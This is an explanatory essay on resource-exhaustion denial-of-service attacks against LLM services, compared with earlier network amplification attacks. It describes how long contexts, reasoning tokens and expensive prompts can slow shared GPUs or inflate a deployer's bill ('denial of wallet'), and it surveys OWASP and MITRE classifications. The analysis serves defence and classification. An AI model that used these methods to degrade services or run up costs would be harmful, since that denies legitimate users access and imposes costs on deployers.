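# Denial-of-service attacks on LLM services through resource exhaustion, compared with earlier attacks on web and cloud computing

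## How an LLM service uses computing power and charges for it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text piece by piece. An LLM service runs such a model for other people over the internet, as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an interface on which companies build their own products. Some attacks on these services work by resource exhaustion, which means the attacker makes the service use up a limited resource such as memory, processor time or money. These are denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which stop or unacceptably delay legitimate use of a service. The service doesn't have to crash for an attack to do harm, because a request of a few words can set off minutes of work on expensive hardware while other people wait or somebody's bill grows. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that efficiency gives the companies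 that run models more capacity and their customers shorter waits and lower costs. Wasted work can therefore hurt both.

Web servers and cloud customers faced resource-exhaustion attacks long before LLMs existed. How closely attacks on LLM services resemble those earlier attacks depends on what computing resources a request uses and who pays for them.

### One request, from input to answer

The service first splits the incoming text into tokens, the units of text that a model takes in and produces. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Splitting the text takes very little computing power. The forward pass, in which the hardware runs tokens through all the layers of the model, takes much more. The hardware is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel.

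Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, divide the work into two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole input, normally in a single pass, and stores intermediate results for every token. In decode, it produces the answer one token per pass, because each new token depends on all those before it. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but they spend most of decode idle while data loads from memory, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Every decode pass has to load the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model), and for a single user each load yields just one token.

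Ramani and Tantawi put numbers on this for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model with 8 billion weights, on an Nvidia H100 GPU. They fitted three constants to measured response times. Each pass has a fixed cost α of 6.68 milliseconds, which includes loading the weights. Each token processed adds a computing cost β of 0.0201 milliseconds, and each stored token that the GPU reads back adds γ, or 0.0000552 milliseconds. For a request with n input tokens and m output tokens, alone on the machine and with its input handled in one pass, their model gives:

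- prefill time = α + (β + γ) × n
- decode time = m × [α + β + γ × (n + (m + 1)/2)]

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that one commercial platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. Its totals give an average of about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request. With the constants above, prefill for a request of this size takes about 0.12 seconds and decode 2.9 seconds. Although the input is fourteen times as long as the output, the output takes about 23 times as long to process. The constants differ for larger models, but the production data show the same pattern. Total duration rose in proportion to output length and hardly depended on input length, which mainly determined the wait for the first token.

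### Why the cost is unknown until the answer ends

Decode stops when the model emits the end-of-sequence token, a special token that marks the end of its output, or when the output reaches the output cap, a maximum length set by the service or its customer. The input alone does not determine the output's length, because the software draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. The same question can therefore get a short answer one time and a long one the next.

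Answers to the same prompt can vary widely in length. For *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), researchers generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On average, the 99th-percentile answer to a prompt was 10.8 times as long as the median answer to that prompt, and the longest tenth of answers made up 35.7% of all the text. A smaller test in *Beyond Prediction* (2026), with 20 runs per prompt on two models, also found wide variation on chat, coding and reasoning tasks, though it covered only three prompts from each dataset.

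The scheduling paper explains such long tails by assuming that the stopping rate p differs from one run to the next, with a probability density near zero proportional to p^(α−1) (this α is a shape parameter, unrelated to the fixed cost above). The probability that an answer exceeds n tokens then falls only as 1/n^α. Some runs enter stretches where stopping is very unlikely, for instance after the opening bracket of a structured data record, which the model will rarely leave unfinished. If the model had the same chance of stopping at every step, very long answers would be exponentially rare, but an exponential distribution, which is based on that assumption, fit adequately for only 10.7% of the 1,000 prompts. A service therefore has to handle occasional very long answers even when all its users are honest.

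Reasoning tokens make a request more expensive and its cost harder to predict. They are the intermediate text that many current models write while working towards an answer, and the user may never see them. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. OpenAI bills them as output and counts them towards the output cap, so a customer who sets the cap too low can pay for input and reasoning but receive no visible answer. The company recommends that new users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output.

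OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per response. At that model's price of $50 per million output tokens, a response of that length costs $6.40. A customer can set a lower maximum to limit the cost, but this also cuts off answers to legitimate requests that need more tokens.

### What the KV cache holds, and why users share a GPU

The intermediate results that prefill stores make up the KV cache, where K and V stand for key and value. These are two lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token, and that later tokens consult in order to take account of the earlier text. With the cache, the GPU does not have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. The price is memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size as:

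cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of two covers keys and values, and the "heads" are parallel units within a layer. Llama-3.1-8B needs 128 kilobytes per token, so the ordinary request above ends up using about 0.8 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 320 kilobytes per token, so one user's 128,000-token conversation takes up about 40 gigabytes, half the memory of an H100.

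Decoding for one user at a time leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused, so services process many requests together in a batch, and each loading of the weights serves all of them. Older systems assembled a batch, ran it and waited for its longest answer before starting the next. Modern ones use continuous batching, in which waiting requests can replace finished ones after every pass. In Ramani and Tantawi's model, the time per pass is a fixed time plus a contribution from each request present, about 0.64 milliseconds for the ordinary request. With 32 such requests in the batch, a pass takes about 27 milliseconds, compared with 7 for a single request. Each user waits 11 seconds for a full answer instead of 3, but the GPU produces nearly nine times as much text per second. That gain is too large for providers to give up, so requests from different users share a GPU.

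Users also share the GPU's memory. Serving programs such as vLLM, which is open-source and widely used, assign the KV cache small blocks from a common pool as each text grows, and take them back when the request ends. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model take up 16, leaving room for roughly 80 ordinary requests. By default, vLLM admits up to 256 requests to a batch, so memory tends to run out before places in the batch do. When that happens, the server must either hold back new requests or interrupt a running one and move its cache elsewhere or recompute it later, according to *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

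Requests in the same batch can slow each other down even when there is room for all of them. In every pass, the GPU reads the caches of all requests in the batch. Wang and colleagues found that this reading step slowed steadily as the total cache grew, while the purely arithmetic steps did not. Ramani and Tantawi's constants imply that one request with 100,000 stored tokens would add about 5.5 milliseconds to every pass for the whole batch.

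### Who pays, and how

Billing for an LLM service involves three parties. The provider runs the model, the deployer builds an application on it, such as a shop's customer-service assistant, and the user types into that application. One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT.

A deployer usually pays the provider per token, while its own users may pay nothing or a price unrelated to the number of tokens they cause. Extra tokens inflate the deployer's bill most directly under this arrangement.

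People who use a provider's own chatbot generally pay a flat subscription. OpenAI charges $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* page lists larger plans at $100, $200 and $500. Extra questions bring in no extra money, so the provider bears their cost and protects itself with usage limits. Free tiers work the same way but have tighter limits. When OpenAI introduced its $8 Go plan, it promised ten times as many messages as free users got.

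A deployer can also run an openly available model on hardware that it owns or rents. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a marketplace that sells both access charged by usage and GPU machines on demand. A deployer with a fixed set of machines pays by time rather than by token, so a flood of useless output takes up capacity but does not raise the bill until the deployer adds machines.

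Where the provider does bill per token, the basic formula is short:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Reasoning tokens count as output tokens for billing. The customer pays for the tokens generated, not for the maximum allowed, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*.

Most providers charge less for cached input. If many requests begin with the same text, such as a deployer's standing instructions, the provider can keep the KV cache for that text and skip its prefill. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list showed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed the same input and output prices, and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.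 Both companies charge at least 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store text in the cache. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that don't need an immediate response.

At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices, the ordinary request costs a little over six cents. In the second row below, 5,000 of the input tokens are already stored, and the charge for storing them was part of an earlier request's cost. The third row adds 10,000 reasoning tokens to the original request.

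| Request | Input charge | Output charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,850 input and 410 output tokens | $0.0468 | $0.0164 | $0.063 |
| Same, with 5,000 input tokens from the cache | $0.0088 | $0.0164 | $0.025 |
| Same as the first, plus 10,000 reasoning tokens | $0.0468 | $0.4164 | $0.463 |

The reasoning multiplies the bill by seven, although the user sends the same text and may see an answer of the same length.

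These charges follow the provider's work only loosely. The formula is linear in tokens, but the amount of reading from the KV cache is not. Li and colleagues show that with S input tokens and T output tokens, the GPU reads T × S + T(T − 1)/2 stored tokens during decode. One request with 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens is billed the same as a hundred requests with 1,000 input and 100 output tokens each, but it causes about a hundred times as much cache reading. Providers differ in whether they charge more per token for long requests. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts above 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic bills a 900,000-token request to its recent models at the same rate per token as a 9,000-token one.

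## When slowing a service counts as denying it

Requests that share a GPU slow one another down even when there is no attack. A definition of denial of service therefore needs a limit on acceptable delay, to distinguish an attack's effect from ordinary waiting.

### Definitions based on waiting time

Availability here means that authorised users get a service within the time they need it. Computer scientists began to define its loss precisely in the early 1980s, when many people shared one large machine. Virgil Gligor proposed a general definition in *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983) and traced every known case to interuser dependency, where one user's work can succeed only if another user behaves properly. In *A Formal Specification and Verification Method*, Yu and Gligor (1988) specified that one group of authorised users denies service to another if it makes the service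 unavailable to them for longer than the "intended (and advertised)" waiting time.

Service designers can make a weak or a strong promise about that time. UC Davis' *Lecture 8, April 15* (2026) sets out both for a process p, meaning a running program that needs resources:

- Finite waiting time: from every state of the system, p eventually reaches a state in which it has its resources and runs.
- Maximum waiting time: there is a fixed limit M, the same for all processes, and p always reaches such a state within M.

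Yu and Gligor used the finite promise because the time-sharing systems of their day rarely stated a maximum. The finite promise gives users of an LLM service almost no protection, because the output cap ends every answer and a fair queue therefore keeps moving even under attack. Ramani and Tantawi's constants imply that an answer of 128,000 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B takes about 22 minutes on an otherwise idle H100. If the server handled one request at a time, the finite promise would still be met when the next person in line waited 22 minutes for a three-second answer.

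A strict maximum waiting time has the opposite fault of counting ordinary delays as denial of service, because very long answers occasionally occur even when all users are honest. Millen (1992) also suggested probabilistic waiting-time policies in *A resource allocation model for denial of service*. For a chatbot, such a policy might require that 99% of users see the first word of their answer within two seconds, which allows occasional delays but not a lasting slowdown.

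The US standards agency NIST also includes delay in its glossary entry for *denial of service (DoS)*. One definition covers "the delaying of time-critical operations", with a note that time-critical can mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. Another covers the delaying of system operations in general and sets no threshold, so read literally, it would count any delay as a denial of service. NIST collects the glossary's wording from many publications and warns against treating any of it as official or preferred, so the two definitions don't have to agree.

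*Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006), published as RFC 4732 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, defines a denial-of-service attack as one in which one or more machines target a victim and attempt to prevent it from doing useful work. This definition depends on what the attacker attempts, so it includes attacks that fail. Yu and Gligor instead defined denial of service as an outcome, which can occur without anyone attempting it.

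### The argument, step by step

The case for treating a slowdown as a denial of service has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Availability includes timeliness.
2. The resource that the service needs is finite, and users share it.
3. The attacker's demand makes legitimate users wait longer than they can tolerate.
4. The attacker has therefore denied them the service, even though nothing has crashed.

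The first premise uses "denial" more broadly than some older definitions, which leave out delay, and an obvious objection is that this stretches the word too far. One of several definitions that the telecommunications standards body ATIS lists under *denial of service (DoS)* covers only actions that prevent part of an information system from functioning. But a definition without delay would exclude a voice assistant that takes a minute to reply, although nobody could hold a conversation with it. It is harder to decide who sets the limit on delay. Yu and Gligor relied on an advertised waiting time, but most public chatbots advertise none, so the only guide left is what the service is for. The same attack on the same hardware could therefore deny service to one customer but not to another. For example, a ten-minute delay ruins a live conversation but does no harm to someone who has accepted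 a slower response in return for Anthropic's half-price rate.

The second premise holds for most LLM services because of continuous batching. It fails if a deployer has a GPU to itself and only one person uses it, since that person's long requests delay nobody else. Yu and Gligor made the same point more generally when they wrote that a service with zero waiting time is in effect private and cannot be denied.

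Yu and Gligor also separated legitimate dependencies, such as two people editing one file, from undesirable ones between people who haven't chosen to share anything. Two strangers whose prompts land in the same batch have the undesirable kind. Yu and Gligor wanted designers to eliminate these dependencies, and they named missing or badly enforced resource quotas as the most common source. LLM providers cannot eliminate them all without giving up batching, so providers that keep batching can only limit how much one user slows another.

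Even limiting it is difficult, because Millen's model requires processes to state their needs. A resource monitor admits a process only if its requirements fit the machine's capacity and no unit will be held longer than a known maximum. UC Davis works through an example in which n processes take turns on one processor and each completes in bounded time. The longest possible cycle is

n × [t_a + ⌊M_h/d + 1⌋ × (q + t_CPU) + t_d]

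Here M_h is the longest time any process holds a resource, q is the length of a turn, and d is the least progress a process makes in one turn. The other terms are the times needed to allocate resources, assign the processor and release everything at the end. Because the guarantee depends on the worst case, M_h, and an LLM server cannot know an answer's length in advance, the formula has to use the output cap. A cap of 128,000 tokens is about 312 times the average output in Nixon and colleagues' data, so the guaranteed maximum wait is far longer than the usual wait.

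Cloud computing also weakens the second premise. A deployer that can rent more machines on demand may never run out of computing power, so its budget becomes the limit.

The third premise is about cause. Write W(L) for the wait when only legitimate users are present, and W(L + A) for the wait when the attacker's requests are added. The attack has denied service if

W(L) ≤ M < W(L + A)

The UC Davis definition assumes that there would be enough resources if the other processes were absent, and treats too little capacity as a different problem. If legitimate users alone would already wait longer than M, the attacker may lengthen the delay but did not cause the failure.

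### A service that is slow but still running

The previous section's example had 32 ordinary requests in one batch on an H100, each taking about 11 seconds to answer. Suppose two more requests join, each with 100,000 stored tokens. With the same constants, each pass takes about 11 milliseconds longer, so an ordinary answer takes nearly 16 seconds. Every user still gets a complete answer, and a monitoring program that only checks whether the server responds will not detect the slowdown.

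The two requests have denied service to the other users if the deployer promised answers within 12 seconds, but not if it promised them within 20. The classification depends on a promise, just as a train's punctuality depends on its timetable. The promise has to come before the incident, because a provider that sets its limit afterwards can choose whether to count any slowdown as an attack.

Yu and Gligor also warned that people outside the affected group may not notice a denial of service, so relying on system operators to detect one is inadequate. This problem is worse for LLM services because answers can be slow for many innocent reasons. A user who waits 16 seconds cannot tell whether the question was hard, the service was busy or someone else was flooding it.

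### A request that crashes the server

A crash is easier to recognise as denial of service than a slowdown is. In 2025 vLLM's developers fixed a bug (CVE-2025-48942) that let a single request with an invalid description of the desired output format shut down the whole server. The program failed to handle the error, and everyone connected to the server lost service until it restarted, even though it had not run out of any resource.

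A request that crashes a server by triggering a bug is clearly a denial-of-service attack if its sender meant to cause the crash, but it is not resource exhaustion. Handley and Rescorla likewise distinguish attacks that exploit poor software from attacks that use up something finite. Programmers can patch a bug once they know of it, but they cannot make GPU time unlimited. An attack can also be of both kinds, since a server that runs out of memory may crash if its programmers never planned for that.

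Yu and Gligor gave three reasons against using crashes to define denial of service. A crash need not deny service, because another machine may take over within the permitted time. Denial can also occur without a crash, and engineers do not agree on what counts as a crash. The vLLM bug illustrates the first reason. A deployer with one server loses service until the model reloads, whereas a deployer with ten may lose a few answers in progress and route later requests to the other nine. If the attacker keeps sending the request, those servers will crash too.

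Crash and exhaustion also differ in what happens after the attack. Handley and Rescorla call processor time self-renewing, because it becomes available again once the attack stops, while a full disk stays full until someone clears it. GPU time and KV cache memory are also self-renewing, but a budget is not. Handley and Rescorla describe small websites whose hosting contract allowed a fixed amount of traffic a day, so an attacker could use up the allowance and get the site suspended. A deployer with a fixed monthly spending limit at its provider faces the same danger. Once an attacker uses up the limit, the provider rejects requests from all of the deployer's users, even if its GPUs have plenty of capacity. Handley and Rescorla suggest that a "financial denial-of-service" may be possible when the victim pays for its traffic and has no such quota.

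They also note that a machine at full capacity should ideally keep doing the same amount of useful work however many more requests arrive. Some systems instead suffer from livelock, in which useful work falls as demand rises because the machine spends its time on tasks it will never finish. An LLM server that keeps discarding and recomputing KV caches could suffer a similar decline, harming other users more than the attacker's share of the requests would suggest.

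### DeepSeek in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on January 20, 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On January 27 its users had trouble registering and logging in. DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and temporarily limited new registrations, while existing users could still log in. The Chinese security companies QiAnXin and NSFOCUS reported floods of network traffic against DeepSeek during the same period. Attackers bounced some of this traffic off other organisations' servers, and by January 30 some was also coming from networks of hijacked devices.

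That is good evidence of an attack in Handley and Rescorla's sense. It is much less clear how much of the disruption the attack caused. Millions of new users had arrived within days, and on February 6 DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its programming interface because it was short of server capacity. Legitimate demand, W(L), may already have exceeded capacity, M, at the busiest times. Only DeepSeek could settle this, by comparing the two hour by hour, and it has not published those figures.

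Handley and Rescorla argue that a sufficiently subtle attack is in principle indistinguishable from a flash crowd, an unexpected rush of honest users. The floods against DeepSeek were obvious enough for investigators to recognise as hostile, but that doesn't establish how long users would have waited without them. The reported floods were also of the older network kind, so they aren't evidence that anyone tied up the company's GPUs with prompts that require heavy computation.

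The registration limit, though a defence, also denied service to some people, because it protected existing users by turning new ones away. Handley and Rescorla describe a smaller version of this problem, in which an attacker deliberately enters several wrong passwords to lock an account and shut out its owner.

### Whether intent matters

Yu and Gligor's definition does not mention intent, so a person who pastes a huge document into a chatbot can deny service to other users without knowing that they exist. Under one of the British government definitions in ATIS's entry, the causes may be accidental or malicious. Handley and Rescorla include an attempt to do harm in their definition of an attack, but add that failed links, flash crowds and misconfigured programs can also exhaust resources. In RFC 8612, a later IETF document on defences, Mortensen describes distributed attacks as intended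 to harm the target's availability or functionality.

These positions are compatible if "denial of service" means what happens to users and "denial-of-service attack" means something a person does on purpose. Intent matters to a prosecutor, and to an operator deciding whether to block an account, but an engineer deciding how many GPUs to buy only needs to know the effect on users.

Yu and Gligor's definition refers to "authorised users". Meadows, in *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service*, objected that attackers on open networks often strike before anyone has checked who they are, so the access-control remedies of Gligor and Millen come too late. UC Davis therefore counts everyone with access to the service as a user, whether or not the rules permit that access. In attacks on LLM services, the attacker is often an authorised user again, who has an account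 or uses a chatbot that needs none, and submits text through the same box as everyone else. Checking whether the person may use the service therefore doesn't prevent the attack.

### Weaknesses and their effects

The US non-profit MITRE runs Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list that gives engineers shared names for mistakes in the design and building of software and hardware. One entry, *CWE-400*, "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption", applies when a product does not properly control how it allocates and maintains a limited resource. The listed consequences include the product slowing down, crashing or locking out legitimate users. MITRE marks this weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine learning.

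MITRE nevertheless discourages people from assigning CWE-400 to actual vulnerabilities and asks them to find the specific mistake instead. Too many had used it for any bug that resulted in heavy resource use, which confuses a weakness with its effect. CWE-770, allocation of resources without limits or throttling, fits better if a deployer never set an output cap or a per-user quota. CWE-410, an insufficient resource pool, fits better if the provider bought too few GPUs. The vLLM crash belongs with errors that a program fails to handle, even though its effect was denial of service.

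MITRE's *CWE-405*, a narrower class within CWE-400, covers asymmetric consumption, in which an adversary can make a product use excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving authorisation. The usual measure is the amplification factor, which is the amount of a resource the victim must use divided by the amount the attacker uses. The factor can change greatly with the unit chosen. If a 100-token question causes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the factor is 100 in tokens. In dollars, it depends on who pays. On a free chatbot, the attacker pays nothing and the deployer pays for every token, so the factor has no upper limit. An attacker who buys access directly from the provider pays for those tokens, so the asymmetry in money may disappear even though other users still have to wait.

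### From Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks for LLM applications. The first edition, in 2023, ranked "Model Denial of Service" fourth. That entry covered attacks that make a model consume so many resources that service gets worse for everyone, which may also cost the operator a lot of money. "Model Theft" was a separate entry, ranked tenth.

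The 2025 edition replaced both entries with a broader one, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which applies when an application lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one use of the model to produce output). Four of its seven examples involve overload or cost: floods of inputs of varying length, repeated inputs too long for the model, unusually demanding queries, and denial of wallet, in which the attacker runs up charges on a pay-per-use service. The other three involve theft: collecting enough answers to copy part of a model, using its output to train a competing one, and extracting internal details through side channels, which are indirect clues that a system leaks.

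Model extraction arguably belongs in this entry because it usually takes a great many queries, so a limit on queries hinders both copying and flooding. This gives the entry some unity as a list of weaknesses, but much less as a description of denial of service. Someone who copies a model patiently, pays for every token and stays within the rate limits makes nobody wait and exhausts nothing. If the provider had unlimited GPUs, flooding would stop being a problem, but copying would do as much harm as before. Several of the recommended defences reflect this difference. For example, hiding the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens makes copying harder but saves no computing power. Side-channel attacks fit the entry worst of all, since their danger need not depend on the number of queries.

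The third edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLMs came out in August 2026 and moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth, as LLM06:2026. OWASP (2026) says the edition draws on the work of hundreds of experts and research on thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary that quotes the document at length, the entry now centres on cost asymmetry. OWASP is concerned about attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", whether by crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. Reasoning models, requests with images or sound, and chains of connected tools raise the cost of a single input. OWASP therefore recommends spending caps and controls that count tokens, because a limit on the number of requests doesn't stop a single very expensive one.

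This emphasis brings the entry close to CWE-405. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* still includes model cloning, a form of theft, among the entry's harms. Someone who clones a model can gain far more value than the queries cost, but the provider does not have to do disproportionate work.

The new rank combines practitioners' votes, which carry about three-quarters of the weight, with incident data, which carries one-quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases and, according to Cyber Security News, in collections of AI-related harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that prompt injection, in which an input changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, came first overall but would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP argues that the gap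 exists because companies already work hard to stop such attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database.

Public records probably understate cost attacks too, because a deployer with an inflated bill has no software bug to report and some reason to keep quiet. A crash in vLLM, by contrast, gets a public identifier because many people run the same code and need the patch. Sixth place therefore reflects professional judgement more than measured frequency. The entry's emphasis also changed when it rose from tenth, so the rise alone cannot show that such attacks became more common.

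### ATLAS and the conditional taxonomy

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates two techniques that OWASP puts together. Denial of AI Service means degrading or shutting down a service with a flood of requests or with inputs that need heavy, useless computation. Cost Harvesting means sending useless or expensive queries to raise the victim's running costs. ATLAS lists both under Impact, and puts model extraction under Exfiltration, the removal of information. The same expensive prompt can count as denial if it makes other users wait, as cost harvesting if it raises the victim's bill, or as both.

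Dorsett, Mann and Koussas (2025), in *Rethinking Denial-of-Service*, tried to classify attacks by observable conditions instead of outcomes. They use six:

- C0: someone sends malicious requests to a target.
- C1: the requests come from a single source.
- C2: they come from several sources.
- C3: they number fewer than 1,000 packets (the small units in which networks carry data), or make up 10–20% of normal traffic.
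- C4: they target scalable cloud infrastructure.
- C5: they target serverless infrastructure, where the cloud company runs a customer's code on demand and charges for each use.

The type of attack depends on which conditions are met. C0 and C1 together define an ordinary denial of service, and replacing C1 with C2 makes it distributed. Adding C3 makes either kind low-rate. C0 and C4 define economic denial of sustainability, in which the attacker inflates a cloud customer's usage until the service costs too much to run. Denial of wallet requires C0, C1, C4 and C5. The scheme worked for the four cases that Dorsett and colleagues chose, including the 2016 attack by the Mirai network of hijacked devices, but none involved an LLM.

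The next table applies the three classifications to LLM cases. In the last column, the conditions have their literal meaning.

| Case | Unbounded Consumption (2025) | ATLAS | Conditional taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's long-running prompts delay others on a deployer's own GPU | Resource-intensive queries | Denial of AI Service | C0, C1, C3: low-rate denial of service |
| One malformed request crashes the server | No close match | Denial of AI Service, by its effect | C0, C1, C3: low-rate denial of service |
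| Hijacked devices flood a chatbot with requests | Input flood | Denial of AI Service | C0, C2: distributed denial of service |
| One person's useless queries raise a deployer's token bill, and nobody waits | Denial of wallet | Cost Harvesting | C0, C1, C4, and C5 if the token service counts as serverless: denial of wallet |
| One person copies a model through paid queries | Model extraction | Extraction, under Exfiltration | C0, C1: denial of service |

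The conditional taxonomy cannot separate the first two cases because it has no condition for how much work a request causes. It counts packets, and a prompt that occupies a GPU for 20 minutes may fit into one packet. The last row is plainly wrong because the paper defines C1 inconsistently. Dorsett and colleagues define it in one place as "denial of service in any capacity" and elsewhere as requests from a single source. Under the first definition, copying a model would not qualify, but the test would be circular. Under the second, any malicious request from one machine counts as denial of service.

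The scheme also depends on intent, because C0 requires malicious requests. This excludes a surge of honest users, although C1 to C5 would not help an investigator distinguish one from an attack. Dorsett and colleagues plan to add intent, persistence and recovery time as separate conditions, and to replace yes-or-no conditions with degrees. For LLM services, the most useful additions would be how much computation each request requires and who pays for it.

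### Impaired availability in criminal law

Criminal law in the United States, Britain and the European Union covers attacks that do not crash anything, but the threshold varies. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or commands and so intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. It defines damage to include any impairment to the availability of data, a program or a system. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union*, a 2011 civil case, a federal appeals court accepted that a flood of calls and emails could be damage because it reduced a company's ability to use its phones and email.

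Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised and commits in order to impair a computer's operation or hinder access to a program or data. Temporary impairment is enough, and so is recklessness about causing it. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems has a higher threshold. Member states must make it a crime to seriously hinder a system's functioning, or to interrupt it, intentionally and without right, at least when the case is not minor. A few seconds' extra delay in a chatbot's answers could meet the British wording more easily than the EU's.

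Lack of authorisation is hard to prove for LLM services, because the provider invites people to send prompts. British judges considered a similar problem in 2006, after a man named Lennon sent about five million emails to the company that had dismissed him. They held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. The same reasoning could apply to prompts, but purpose would be much harder to prove from a handful of long-running requests, since honest users also ask questions that take a model minutes to answer.

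## Earlier attacks that exhausted networks and web servers

Lennon needed about five million emails to disrupt his former employer's system, because each one took very little work to receive. Other attackers have looked for messages with a high amplification factor, which use far more of the victim's resources than the sender's.

An attack may exhaust network bandwidth, the memory a server reserves for new connections, the number of requests it can handle at once, or its processor time. A defense that protects one of these resources seldom protects another.

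### Bandwidth

A network link carries a limited number of bits per second. Once hostile traffic fills it, legitimate packets get lost before they reach the server. Discarding hostile packets on arrival doesn't help, because they have already used the link's capacity. However, an attacker who floods the link directly needs at least as much bandwidth as the victim has, and investigators can trace the traffic.

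Reflection removes both obstacles, and attackers used it against DeepSeek in January 2025. It relies on UDP, a way of sending data in which a server answers a request without first checking where it came from. The attacker sends a short request to a public server with the victim's address as the return address (spoofing), so the server sends its answer to the victim. This hides the origin of the attack, and also amplifies it if the answer is longer than the request.

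Rossow (2014), in *Amplification Hell*, looked for the request with the largest answer in each of 14 UDP-based protocols and sent it to public servers. The bandwidth amplification factor in that study is the number of payload bytes (the content of the packets) that the server sends to the victim, divided by the number that the attacker sends to the server. Some of the results were:

| Protocol | Ordinary purpose | Average factor | Average for the worst tenth of servers |
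|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | Setting clocks | 556.9 | 4,670.0 |
| CharGen | Producing test characters | 358.8 | Not calculated |
| Quake 3 | Online games | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| DNS, through open resolvers | Looking up website addresses | 28.7 | 64.1 |
| SNMP | Monitoring devices | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| BitTorrent | Sharing files | 3.8 | 10.3 |

NTP ranked first in amplification because of a debugging command that makes a server list its recent clients. An eight-byte request can return up to 100 packets with 440 bytes of content each, so a full list is 5,500 times as large as the request.

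Rossow left out packet headers, the addressing information around the content, so that the figures would stay valid if the underlying network layers changed. This matters most for very short requests. A CharGen request can be a single byte, but its headers add another 28. Counting headers in both requests and responses lowers CharGen's factor from 359 to about 13, and the maximum for NTP from 5,500 to 1,300. The lower figures are closer to what the victim experiences, because the link has to carry the headers too.

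Amplifiers were also easy to find. Rossow scanned a sample of internet addresses and estimated that about 1.5 million NTP servers and 7.8 million open DNS resolvers were usable, and that an attacker could collect 100,000 NTP servers in a little over three minutes. In mid-2013 hardly anyone seemed to be looking for the NTP command. By February 2014 attackers had used some 4,500 NTP servers to produce a flood of nearly 400 gigabits per second.

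One defence is to remove the amplifiers. Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, in *Exit from Hell?*, monitored and classified amplifiers to find out how their operators could fix them. A campaign in 2014 reduced the number of vulnerable NTP servers by more than 90%, but attackers moved on to other protocols. In 2018 they hit the software site GitHub with 1.35 terabits per second through memcached, a program for storing data temporarily that can return around 50,000 times as much data as it receives. Attackers still switch protocols. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported that reflection through CLDAP, a protocol for company directories, almost disappeared between July and September, while DNS amplification rose by 215%.

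Limiting how often each server answers gives only partial protection, because an attacker with millions of amplifiers can send each of them very few requests. The more fundamental fix is for every network to block outgoing packets with false return addresses. According to figures that Rossow cites, a quarter of the internet's networks still allowed spoofing in July 2013. Networks have little incentive to install the filter because it protects other networks from floods rather than their own.

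### Memory for half-open connections

Most web traffic uses TCP, whose opening handshake makes spoofing harder. The client sends a SYN packet, the server replies with a SYN-ACK that contains a number, and the client confirms by returning that number plus one. A client with a false address never receives the number. Rossow excluded TCP from the study for this reason and because the server's reply is no larger than the packet that prompts it.

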